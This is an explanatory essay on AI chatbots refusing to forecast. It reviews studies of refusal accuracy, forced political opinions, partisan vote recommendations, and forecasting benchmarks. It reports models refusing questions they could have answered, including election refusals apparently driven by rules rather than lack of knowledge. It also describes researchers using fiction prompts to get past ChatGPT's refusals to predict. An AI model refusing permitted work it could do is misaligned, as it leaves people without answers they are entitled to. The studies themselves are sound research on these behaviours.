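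A test can also discourage bluffing without rewarding refusal. Under the Brier score, a model with no information about the answer does better on average by stating 50% than by picking yes or no. Training a model on forecasts scored this way would not encourage it to bluff or refuse.

### Whether models refuse the questions they would get wrong

The case for respecting a refusal is strongest if models refuse when they don't know and answer when they do. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, call this knowledge-aware refusal and measure it in two rounds. In the first, a model may answer each question or decline. In the second, the researchers repeat the questions it declined, with instructions that require an answer, and check whether the forced answers are right.

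Say a model declines 40 questions out of 100. If it gets 80% of the other 60 right but only 20% of the 40 when forced to answer, its refusals were well placed. If it gets 60% right in both groups, its refusals were no better than random.

Pan and colleagues turn such counts into a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the harder of two questions, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. One run shows whether the model refused, but not how likely it was to refuse. The researchers therefore assume that the two chances are related in the same way as two normally distributed variables with correlation *ρ*. They find the *ρ* that best fits the counts and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2). As a check, they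 asked each question 100 times and counted the refusals. The results of this slower method had a correlation of 85% with the index.

They tested 16 models on five datasets. The table gives the average index for five of those models, on four kinds of question.

| What the model had to work with | Average Refusal Index |
|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia, which it had probably seen in training | 0.48 |
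| A misleading passage, with the truth still available | 0.56 |
| Passages that contradicted each other | 0.24 |
| A passage that didn't contain the answer | 0.32 |

Refusals tracked errors moderately well when the model could have found the truth, and much less well when it couldn't. In the tests in the last two rows, half the questions were ordinary Wikipedia ones, because the method needs some questions with right answers. Pan and colleagues didn't test forecasts, but forecasting is closer to those two tests, since no text contains the result of an election that hasn't happened.

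Telling the models to be more cautious made them refuse more often but made little difference to how well they chose what to refuse. Across four sets of instructions, the standard deviation of the refusal rate was 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. More accurate models weren't reliably better at choosing what to refuse either. The company that made the model mattered more, and Anthropic's Claude models did best.

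These numbers partly support the view that refusal is the right answer. The index is above zero, which means that forced answers to questions a model first declined are wrong more often than the answers it volunteers, so readers should trust them less. But the index is also far below 1, so models refuse many questions they would have got right. Researchers could run the same test on forecasts by letting a model decline some questions, then making it answer them, and scoring the forced and volunteered forecasts after the events.

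Some refusals seem to have little to do with knowledge. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) found that ChatGPT became somewhat more willing to match voters with candidates after the midterms, even though its answers to the whole set of questions cited fewer websites on average (5.9, down from 7.3). When it refused before the vote, it set out each candidate's positions and left the choice to the user, so it had the relevant facts. The researchers' preliminary analysis finds the change consistent with a rule tied to an upcoming vote. Such a rule could be defended as a way to keep chatbots from swaying voters, but not on the grounds that the chatbot didn't know enough.

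### Positions that appear under pressure

Opinion tests give the clearest evidence that a forced choice can create a position. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned" and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer, and some of the researchers thought this revealed the model's true leanings.

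Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to choose. Four never picked an option, and even the most compliant model made no valid choice about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, in 63 it argued both sides, and it refused outright in only six.

They then added pressure in stages, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-3.5 models almost never gave valid answers without this pressure, but did so at least 80.6% of the time with it. The GPT-4 models' responses hardly changed. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats began.

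Small changes in wording changed the forced answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. The researchers had switched off the randomness in the models' replies, so chance can't explain the reversals. When models could answer in their own words instead of choosing from options, their positions changed again. The researchers conclude that if a model picks a side only when forced, researchers shouldn't infer its values from that choice.

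These models are now old, but in October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a similar test of current ones. Through the API, the researchers asked whom to vote for in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." IBTimes UK reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to answer the same question.

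Convovo asked for recommendations, not forecasts. A reader who took GPT-6.1 Sol's answers as a prediction that Democrats would win 97% of the races would be badly misled. The study's more general lesson for forecasting is that two models that both decline in their apps can give nearly opposite answers to the same demand for a single name.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer API with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, which isn't how people experience ChatGPT. The refusals in the app suggest this is a fair point about what the public sees. Parikh replied that the apps also gave recommendations when he worded the request differently, and that these largely matched his earlier results. The API doesn't show the model's behavior in isolation either. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* says that every request to Grok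 carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

The rival reading is that forcing an answer reveals a leaning the model already had. A model picking names at random would not choose Democrats 97% of the time. Even the unstable models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way across many different questionnaires, though it concedes that fixed options miss much of what a model would say in open text. The average of forced answers to 62 statements may therefore still measure a leaning, even if the answer to any one statement is close to worthless.

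Parikh tested the two explanations on a sample of 30 races, with web search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was mostly "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide had appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

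Both explanations seem to hold, each for a different model, though thirty races is a small sample. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose brought out a stable tendency. Grok without search mostly refused even when told to choose, and with search its answers leaned the same way as many of its sources. Neither result shows that the model could identify which candidate would suit the voter. A consistent lean can be as uninformed as a random pick, and it is harder to notice because asking again gives the same answer.

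### Giving a percentage instead of refusing

The main reply to this view is that although nobody knows what will happen, that is no reason to say nothing, because people use probabilities precisely when they don't know. Whether it will rain tomorrow has no documented, commonly agreed answer today, yet weather forecasters answer that question every day with a percentage.

Even the question about the best-performing stock has a useful answer. Among 500 large companies, each starts with a 0.2% chance of performing best. A forecaster might raise that for companies whose share prices swing widely, and still say that no company has more than a 2% or 3% chance. That answer gives an investor reason to distrust anyone who names a single stock, and is more useful than "it is difficult to predict the future".

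In their research on abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats, and the instructions for their automatic grader don't mention percentages. "Probably Bose, at about 60%, though juries are hard to predict" might well pass as an abstention, although a reader could use it as a forecast and score it later. A model could therefore get high marks for abstaining on questions about the future while still giving some forecasts.

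Whether "60%" beats a refusal depends on how close it is to the truth. Treat the refusal as a statement of 50% on a yes-or-no question. If the event's true chance is 70%, answering 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, against 0.25 for answering 50%. If the true chance is only 40%, answering 60% scores 0.28 and answering 50% still scores 0.25. The more definite answer is better only when the true chance is above 55%, halfway between the two. A model that says 60% out of habit, with nothing to back it, can make its readers' forecasts worse. (Whether a model has any degree of belief for the number to report is a separate question.)

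The reply does not apply to opinions and recommendations, which no event can prove right or wrong. The strongest evidence for refusing, from Röttger and colleagues and from Convovo, comes from questions that ask for opinions or recommendations. A chatbot pressed in the same way for a forecast can comply honestly if the questioner lets it give a number.

Questions without a base rate are harder. Suppose this is the Harbour Prize's first year, and the chatbot has no information about the four novelists or the jury. It can still give each novelist a 25% chance, as long as it adds that the figure comes only from counting names. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored refusals as equal guesses of this kind. Here the refusal and the percentage contain the same information, but the percentage makes clear that the chatbot does not favour any of the novelists.

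Counting the options works only when the question comes with a natural list. Suppose someone asks whether the first message from an alien civilisation will contain numbers. Splitting the chances equally between yes and no gives 50%, but splitting them equally among numbers, pictures and sounds gives a third. The percentage therefore depends on how the question is worded. There are no earlier messages to correct it against, and there won't be enough later ones to test whether the forecaster was well calibrated.

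Most real questions fall between the prize and the aliens. A forecaster can usually start from the record of some group of past cases, even if it is only the share of all questions on a forecasting site that resolved yes. But the choice of group can affect the forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about the case. For a new party's first election, the record of all new parties and the record of parties founded by sitting ministers might give very different chances. If a chatbot answers "15%" without naming the group it used, the reader can't check the most doubtful step in the forecast.

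A bare percentage also leaves out how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads will say 50% for the next toss, and so will someone who has never seen the coin. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate, but should make the second suspect the coin is biased. Similarly, if two chatbots give a candidate 60%, one after reading fifty polls and the other from the party label alone, readers should expect the second number to change much more when the next poll comes out. Readers can ask a chatbot what its number is based on and what would change it. When the chatbot has only the party label, "60%, from how this state usually votes" is a better answer than a refusal, but for the aliens, "I can't put a meaningful number on that" is better than 50%.

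## The view that the refusal hides a forecast

Post-training can make a chatbot decline to forecast without erasing what the base model learned about candidates, polls and past elections. People who hold this view think the forecast is still in the model and that pressing the chatbot brings it out.

The pattern of refusals gives this view some support. A model that lacked information should give no useful forecast however anyone asks, yet chatbots often answer once the questioner changes the wording or asks for a percentage. That alone is weak evidence, since a model can always make up an answer. If the refusal hides a forecast, the answers should be more accurate than guesses, and different ways of getting past the refusal should produce roughly the same answer.

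### Stories about the 2022 Oscars

Two economists at Baylor University in Texas tried this on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, with the older GPT-3.5 and the new GPT-4. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked about events of 2022. Both models' training text ended in September 2021, before these events, but the researchers already knew the results and could score the answers at once.

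For the Academy Awards of March 2022, they compared two prompts. The direct prompt listed the nominees, asked which was most likely to win, and told the model to consider the buzz around them and patterns from earlier years. The narrative prompt began "Write a scene in which a family is watching the 2022 academy awards". It listed the same nominees and asked for the scene to end with the presenter announcing the winner. Two research assistants with separate accounts each ran each prompt 50 times, which gave 100 replies per prompt for each model. The table shows how many of those replies named the real winner.

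| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor: Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Best Actress: Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Best Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Best Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Best Picture: *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

(For GPT-4 on Best Picture, Pham and Cunningham give 2 and 18 in one place and 3 and 17 in another.)

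Many of the direct replies were refusals to predict. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose 48 times and listed several names 26 times. In the stories it never declined, and it gave more than one name only three times.

Asking for a story didn't always produce the right name. GPT-3.5 had J. K. Simmons win Best Supporting Actor in 83 stories and Olivia Colman win Best Actress in 69, but both lost. GPT-4 failed on Best Picture, picking the winner 18% of the time, a little above the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten films. Pham and Cunningham suggest that the longer list of nominees may have made that award harder to predict.

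The experiment also covers only five awards. A hundred stories about Best Actor show how consistently GPT-4 names Smith, but they amount to only one forecast. The winner GPT-4 named most often in its stories was right in all four acting categories and wrong for Best Picture. Someone guessing blindly among five nominees would get all four acting awards right about once in 625 tries, so GPT-4 was probably using some real information. GPT-3.5's most frequent choice was right in only two of the four.

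### Inflation according to Jerome Powell

The researchers then turned to US inflation and unemployment. Both models refused the direct question in every run, so the forecasts came only from the stories. In one story, an unnamed economist lectures undergraduates and reads out the two rates month by month, starting with September 2021. In the other, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, does the same in a speech set in October 2022.

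The economist's inflation figures were poor. With GPT-4, the spread of figures across 100 stories included the inflation rate published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland for only four months. Figures from the Powell stories were better, but they came closest to a University of Michigan survey of the inflation that consumers *expected*. GPT-4's spread for these stories included the survey's number every month, but for eight months only an outlying story came near the actual rate.

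Even that is a lenient test, because a wide enough spread will include almost any number. For October 2021, the first month after the training text ended, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. As a one-month forecast, that range is too wide to help a central bank set interest rates.

GPT-4's best economic results were for unemployment. Its Powell figures clustered tightly, followed the fall in unemployment over the year, and included the official rate every month. But a forecaster who assumed that unemployment would keep falling might have done well too.

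The difference between the two speakers is a problem for the view that a refusal hides one ready-made forecast, because a single forecast of inflation in May 2022 should be the same whichever speaker gives it. A defender could reply that Powell's name steers the model towards better-informed text, such as central bank statements, and that a good prompt leads it to the best material. That may be so, but then the questioner has to know which character to choose, and the researchers could tell that Powell was the better one only because they had the real figures.

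Adding true and relevant facts to the prompt made GPT-4's forecasts less accurate. In a third version, the researchers told the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. This should have pushed inflation forecasts up, but GPT-4's typical inflation figures fell and moved further from the real ones. Its unemployment figures also got less accurate. GPT-3.5's inflation figures did jump in March 2022, but its figures for the months *before* the invasion also changed, which the war can't have caused. The extra sentences seem to have altered the whole story, including parts they had no bearing on.

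### Leaving out the refusals

The Oscar results can test the idea that refusal only hides answers. Suppose a model names each nominee with some probability, and post-training sometimes replaces the name with a refusal. If refusals replace every name at the same rate, excluding them should recover the original probabilities. The stories, which contain almost no refusals, should then show the same probabilities.

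For Best Actor, 26 of GPT-4's direct replies named a single person, with Smith named in 19 (73%) and Denzel Washington in seven. In the stories, Smith won 97 times and Washington never won. If each actor had the same chance of being named in both formats, all seven Washington picks would fall among the 26 direct replies only about once in 100,000 times. So the story format removed the refusals and also changed how often GPT-4 picked each actor.

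GPT-4 may have been more likely to refuse when it would otherwise have named Smith, though. On the most generous assumption, all 74 refusals and lists took the place of Smith, which would give 93 for Smith and seven for Washington. Even then, seven Washingtons in one set and none in the other would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The result for Best Actress is different because the favourite changed. Of GPT-4's direct replies, 59 named one of three women: Kristen Stewart had 26, Colman 20 and Chastain 13, or 22%. In the stories, Chastain became the favourite with 42% and Stewart fell to second with 24%. Refusals could account for this only if about 29 of the 40 had hidden a forecast that Chastain would win, a much higher share than among the open answers.

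GPT-3.5 is the clearest case, in the same category. Asked directly, it named Stewart in 68 of 100 replies, so at most 32 could have been refusals that hid a different forecast. In the stories it named Colman 69 times. Removing refusals could explain at most 32 of those, so the story prompt must have changed answers that GPT-3.5 was already willing to give. Both answers were wrong. On Best Actor, the story prompt made GPT-3.5 less consistent. Asked directly, it picked a single actor 17 times, always Smith, but it picked Smith in only 80 of the 100 stories.

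The check is less exact for the two supporting awards. GPT-4 picked DeBose in at least 35 of 57 possible single picks (61%). If most of the other 22 replies were lists, her share could have been close to the 99% she had in the stories. For Kotsur, the researchers' wording could mean that lists and refusals made up 34% of the direct replies together, or 34% each. His share of single picks was therefore either 38% or 78%, both well below the 100% he had in the stories.

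This check still supports a weaker version of the view, that the refusals hid some information. When asked directly, GPT-4 already picked Smith and DeBose most often in their categories, and it may have done the same with Kotsur. Someone who asked directly many times, threw out the non-answers and took the most common name would have got at least two of the four acting awards right without asking for any fiction. But the story also changed the forecast. It clearly replaced a wrong favourite with a right one only for Best Actress, and nobody could have told in advance whether the change was for the better.

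Pham and Cunningham also didn't test a direct prompt that demanded one name, such as "Name one nominee, with no hedging". Their narrative prompt combines permission to guess, a demand for a single winner and a request for fiction, while their direct prompt allows a list, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from demanding one name. Academy voters and people who write family scenes may also both like a moving result, which could explain why the story helped with the Oscars. A method that works for that reason would be little use for forecasting inflation.

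They offer two explanations. OpenAI's usage policies at the time restricted tailored financial advice, high-stakes automated decisions and gambling, and they suspect the company made ChatGPT reluctant to predict for that reason. Storytelling broke none of these rules. Alternatively, writing fiction might somehow help the model combine what it learned in training. They call this speculation, since they tested only two models from one company.

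### Whether the winners had leaked into the training data

GPT-4 named Kotsur in all 100 stories, although its training text supposedly ended before the nominations and before the other film awards that usually point to the Oscar winners. Leakage may explain this consistency. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the ceremony. Even if most of the training text predates the cutoff, it could include a few later documents, and the conversations used for post-training could contain later facts. A handful of mentions of the winners might be enough to make the stories favor them.

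Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking questions they thought nobody could have answered from text written before the cutoff. They asked for the last four teams and the champion in the 2022 US college basketball tournament, the winning lottery numbers on several dates, and the highest-grossing films of January to April 2022. Both models failed on all of these, with both direct and narrative prompts. The assistants also collected the Oscar answers between 1 April and 4 May 2023, before OpenAI offered web search to ChatGPT subscribers around 12 May, and they didn't switch it on for the later economic questions.

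These checks rule out the possibility that GPT-4 was looking up the answers, and make it unlikely that its training included much text from 2022. They are less effective at ruling out a small amount. Few documents contain the lottery numbers for a given day, so GPT-4 could have been trained on some news from 2022 and still have been unable to give them. The basketball champion is a better test, because many articles would mention it.

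GPT-4's failure on Best Picture may be better evidence than any of these. An article listing the Oscar winners would normally include that award, so a leak that revealed four actors should have revealed *CODA* too. GPT-4's 18% on Best Picture suggests that it was not simply repeating a list from its training data. The data could still have included a partial leak, such as profiles of individual actors.

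The July 2024 revision, retitled *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, adds a rerun from May 2024. By then OpenAI had updated GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023, so that data included the winners. GPT-3.5's training data now ended in January 2022, still two months before the ceremony.

| Share naming the winner, May 2024 | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
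|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best Actress | 52% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Best Picture | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

Pham and Cunningham argue that GPT-4's lower accuracy in 2023 shows it was forecasting then and recalling facts in 2024. The jump in its Best Picture accuracy in the stories, from 18% to 100%, supports this. But their economic results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the training data. In 2024, GPT-4 matched the official unemployment rates in every Powell story but still got inflation wrong, even though its training data included both. Pham and Cunningham think this may be because governments publish several measures of inflation and the prompt didn't specify one.

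They also conclude that stories consistently did better than direct questions. That overstates the 2024 results for GPT-3.5, the only model in the rerun that was still forecasting. It named Smith every time with both prompts, and for Best Actress the story gained one percentage point. Once the direct question got as many right answers as the story, there was nothing left for the fiction to add. (Whether GPT-3.5 had become so sure of Smith because of three more months of film news or because of a leak is hard to say.)

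GPT-4's 2024 result on Best Picture is the paper's strongest evidence that an unhelpful reply can hide an answer the model has. The winner was in GPT-4's training data, and the model named it in all 100 stories but only twice when asked directly. The direct prompt asked which film was "most likely to win" and mentioned buzz, so GPT-4 may have treated the award as undecided. Because the answer was already a fact, the gap doesn't show that a model's refusals hide equally good forecasts. The outcome of a future event can't be in the training data, which is why Rational Ground's 2026 trial of television scenes on undecided Senate races is useful.

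### A retest on tournament questions

A larger test found that stories usually made forecasts worse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 334 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament between July and September 2024. The questions covered politics, economics, science, sport and other subjects. One was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on the last day of September. The models' training text ended before the questions opened, and Lu gave the models summaries of recent news with each question.

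In the direct prompt, Lu told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for base rates, arguments on both sides, and a range followed by a single percentage. In the narrative prompt, Lu asked for a film script set the day after the question was due to be settled, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, two well-known forecasting experts, discuss what happened and give the probability their models had assigned to it. Lu ran each prompt five times per question and scored the median. The table below gives the Brier scores (lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25). The last two columns come from another 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news on the day each one opened so no later article could give away the result.

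| Model | Direct | Story | Direct, 130 extra questions | Story, 130 extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
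| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

On the main set, 11 of the 12 models scored worse with the story, and the average score worsened from 0.183 to 0.223. The exception, Qwen3-235B, improved by less than the margin of error. On the extra questions, ten models scored worse with the story, and only Qwen3-32B improved much. DeepSeek-V3 beat a constant forecast of 50% when asked directly, but did worse than that constant forecast when it wrote scripts.

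The two prompts differ in more than the fiction. The direct one asked for a long chain of reasoning, while the script had to be under 150 words. Lu also had to tell the models that the experts' predictions are never wrong, because otherwise some scripts had the experts sighing over a failed forecast. That scene is plausible, which shows how the demands of a story can interfere with a forecast. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at length before writing the scene.

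This doesn't overturn the Oscar results either. Pham and Cunningham counted names given by models with no recent news, while Lu collected percentages from later models that had plenty. More importantly, Lu's direct prompt nearly always got an answer, so the story had hardly any refusals to remove. Lu's test shows that fiction is a poor way to improve forecasts that a model will give anyway.

The direct scores still support the more modest version of the view. All 12 were post-trained chat models, and 11 of them did better than a constant 50% when asked for a percentage. A disclaimer in reply to a casual question is therefore poor evidence that the same model couldn't give a useful number. The scores don't show whether that number was hidden, since the models had just read the news and may have done most of the forecasting after the question arrived. For GPT-4o mini, the one model that didn't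 beat 50%, a reader would have done better treating a refusal as 50% than using the forecast.

The only real refusals came from the DeepSeek models, both of which left nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan unanswered. Lu attributes this to censorship in the company's API. The models answered other political questions, so a lack of forecasting ability is an unlikely reason. These nine questions are the study's best candidates for hidden forecasts, but the refusals don't show that the missing answers would have been good.

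### Post-training and calibration

Another argument for the view is that post-training may distort a model's probabilities, so that even a chatbot that agrees to give a percentage may not give the best one it could. Developers train a base model to predict the next token in text, usually with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average by matching how often each token follows in such text. Post-training rewards replies that raters or graders prefer. If they prefer confident answers, or cautious ones, the model's probabilities may move away from those frequencies.

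The argument has a gap, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for matching text. If columnists write "the challenger will win" more often than challengers win, a base model that reproduces their habits perfectly will be well calibrated about what columnists write but will predict challenger wins too often. Training encourages the model to learn what usually happens only to the extent that this helps it predict what people write.

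In Lu's tests, the models' percentages were often no better calibrated in a story than with a direct prompt, although one might expect them to be if a story got around the effects of post-training. Most models were overconfident with direct prompts, especially when they gave high probabilities. With scripts, the two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated with the direct prompt. These tests don't isolate the effect of post-training, because a chat model writing a script has still been post-trained. A researcher could isolate it by putting the same dated questions to a base model and to the chat model built from it.

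### Forecasts implied by exit polls

A hidden forecast might also show up in a model's answers to related questions. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They built these from 573 questions by asking each election question in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Many models refused to say who would win the presidency, so the researchers looked for a forecast in the answers the models did give.

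They used exit polls, which ask people leaving the polling station how they voted and why. They asked each model to predict what percentage of all voters would choose each answer to an exit-poll question, and then to predict the same for Kamala Harris's voters and Donald Trump's voters. If we ignore minor candidates, every voter belongs to one of these two groups, so the three predictions imply how large each group is. If *A* is the predicted percentage among all voters, *H* among Harris voters and *T* among Trump voters, then Harris's implied share of the vote is (*T* − *A*) / (*T* − *H*).

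Suppose, using invented figures, that a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters, 50% of Trump voters and 39% of all voters will name the economy as their main concern. Harris's implied share is then (50 − 39) / (50 − 30), or 55%. Suppose it also predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 50% of Trump voters and 54% of all voters will say they decided before September. Those figures imply a share of (50 − 54) / (50 − 60), or 40%. None of the six percentages looks strange, but the first three imply a Harris win and the other three imply a Trump win.

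Cen and colleagues found this kind of contradiction in the real answers. The same model's answers could imply a Harris victory on one exit-poll question and a Trump victory on another. Random word choice can't explain much of this, because the researchers had turned off random sampling for the models without web search and set it very low for most of the others. If each model's refusal hid a definite forecast, its answers should have pointed to the same winner more consistently.

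The method can exaggerate such contradictions. In the second example, the two groups of voters differ by only ten points, so changing the figure for all voters from 54% to 56% raises Harris's implied share from 40% to 60%. Models tend to write round numbers, and a little rounding could change the implied winner. Most people would also contradict themselves if they had to fill in three columns of exit-poll percentages, even if they had a firm opinion about the election. The test is therefore better evidence that these answers can't be turned into a reliable forecast than that the model had no leaning. Even a consistent implied share would predict only the national vote, but the Electoral College decides the presidency.

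Harris became a candidate after Joe Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024, and all 12 systems used models released before that month. Eight of them had no web search, and their training text can't have contained reporting on a campaign between Harris and Trump, so they had no ready forecast of that race for post-training to hide. They could still have built one from what they had learned about the two politicians and earlier elections. But the forecast would then depend on how they built it, and the exit-poll questions led to different results.

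## The view that only the track record matters

Many forecasting researchers set aside whether a model already had the forecast it gives when pressed or made it up on the spot. They require a probability for every question, wait for the events, and score the results. On this view, if a model's probabilities are more accurate than the available alternatives over a few hundred questions, people have reason to use them, whatever the model believed. A refusal leaves nothing to score, and pressing the model can produce a forecast that researchers can score.

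Questions about the future also have an advantage over exams, because a model can't have memorised what hasn't happened yet. Schoenegger and Park (2023) point out in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* that a model that does well in an exam may have had the questions and answers in its training text.

### How the tests get a number

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. The original version released 1,000 questions every two weeks, all about events that hadn't happened yet. "Market questions" come from websites where people already bet on or forecast the same events. Software uses public statistics to write the "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

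The simplest ForecastBench prompt describes the model as an expert superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. It includes the instruction that the model "MUST give a probability estimate between 0 and 1 UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and, if it can't answer, should give the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. This pressing is neutral because the prompt requires a number without hinting at which one.

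Schoenegger and Park also gave GPT-4 the role of a superforecaster and acknowledged in the prompt that it could not know the answer. They report that the role consistently led GPT-4 to give an explicit probability. When it gave a range, they used the midpoint. Metaculus (2026) runs the major models with one standard prompt in FutureEval, a test it launched in February. It also holds tournaments for forecasting bots that outside developers build.

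Some models still leave gaps, and the organisers have to decide what a gap is worth. Karger and colleagues counted a missing dataset forecast as 50% and replaced a missing market forecast with the human crowd's own figure. They admit that the second rule may look too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an edge just by copying prices from the market websites. The best models answered everything, so the rule didn't affect them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis on a web forum, describes a stricter practice by August 2026: a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear in the rankings, and missing forecasts count as 50%. (Confidence Bench instead treats a refusal as a blind guess among the listed options.)

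### What a refusal costs

Suppose a model answers six of ten yes-or-no questions with a mean Brier score of 0.10 and refuses the other four. The table shows the model's score under different ways of counting the refusals.

| Treatment of the four refusals | Calculation | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.6 / 6 | 0.10 |
| Count them as 50% | (0.6 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.16 |
| Press, and get 90% forecasts that come true half the time | (0.6 + 4 × 0.41) / 10 | 0.224 |
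| Press, and get 90% forecasts that come true nine times in ten | (0.6 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.096 |

A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Such forecasts average 0.41 when half of the events happen and 0.09 when nine in ten do. Because there are only four questions, the nine-in-ten rate is an average over many such sets. Leaving out the refusals gives a misleadingly good score of 0.10.

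The same calculation gives a general rule. Suppose the model answers *n* questions with a mean score of *a* and refuses *m*, and its pressed answers to those *m* average *x*. The overall score is (*na* + 0.25*m*) / (*n* + *m*) if refusals count as 50%, and (*na* + *mx*) / (*n* + *m*) if the researcher presses. Subtracting the first from the second leaves *m*(*x* − 0.25) / (*n* + *m*), so pressing improves the overall score only if the pressed answers average below 0.25. Because *a* cancels out, a good record on the questions the model answered willingly is not in itself a reason to press for the rest.

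Forecasts of 90% beat a constant 50% only if they come true more than 70% of the time, which is again halfway between the two. If a model has no relevant information, a forecast close to 50% worsens its score less. If the four pressed answers were 60% and came true half the time, the total would be 0.164, barely worse than the 0.16 for refusing. A researcher who demands a percentage therefore risks much less than one who demands a name.

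Counting a refusal as 50% can also make pressing look better than it is. If only 16% of questions of some kind resolve yes, someone who gets a refusal can forecast 16% and expect a score of 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134, so pressed answers are worth having only if they beat that. Under the original ForecastBench rule for market questions, they would have to beat the crowd. If the crowd averaged 0.08 on the four refused questions, the model's total without any pressing would be 0.092, better than the 0.096 from the successful pressing in the table.

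### The record from 2023 to 2026

Early results were poor. Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023, and scored it on the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the median human forecast on the same day. The human median was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. The researchers couldn't show that GPT-4 did better than forecasting 50% on every question.

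They suspected that post-training had made GPT-4 hedge towards 50%. Its forecasts varied less than the crowd's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and 23 questions are too few to rule the idea out. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) reports a different tendency, to guess that most events won't happen. In many question sets most events don't, so a model with this tendency can score fairly well without much skill.

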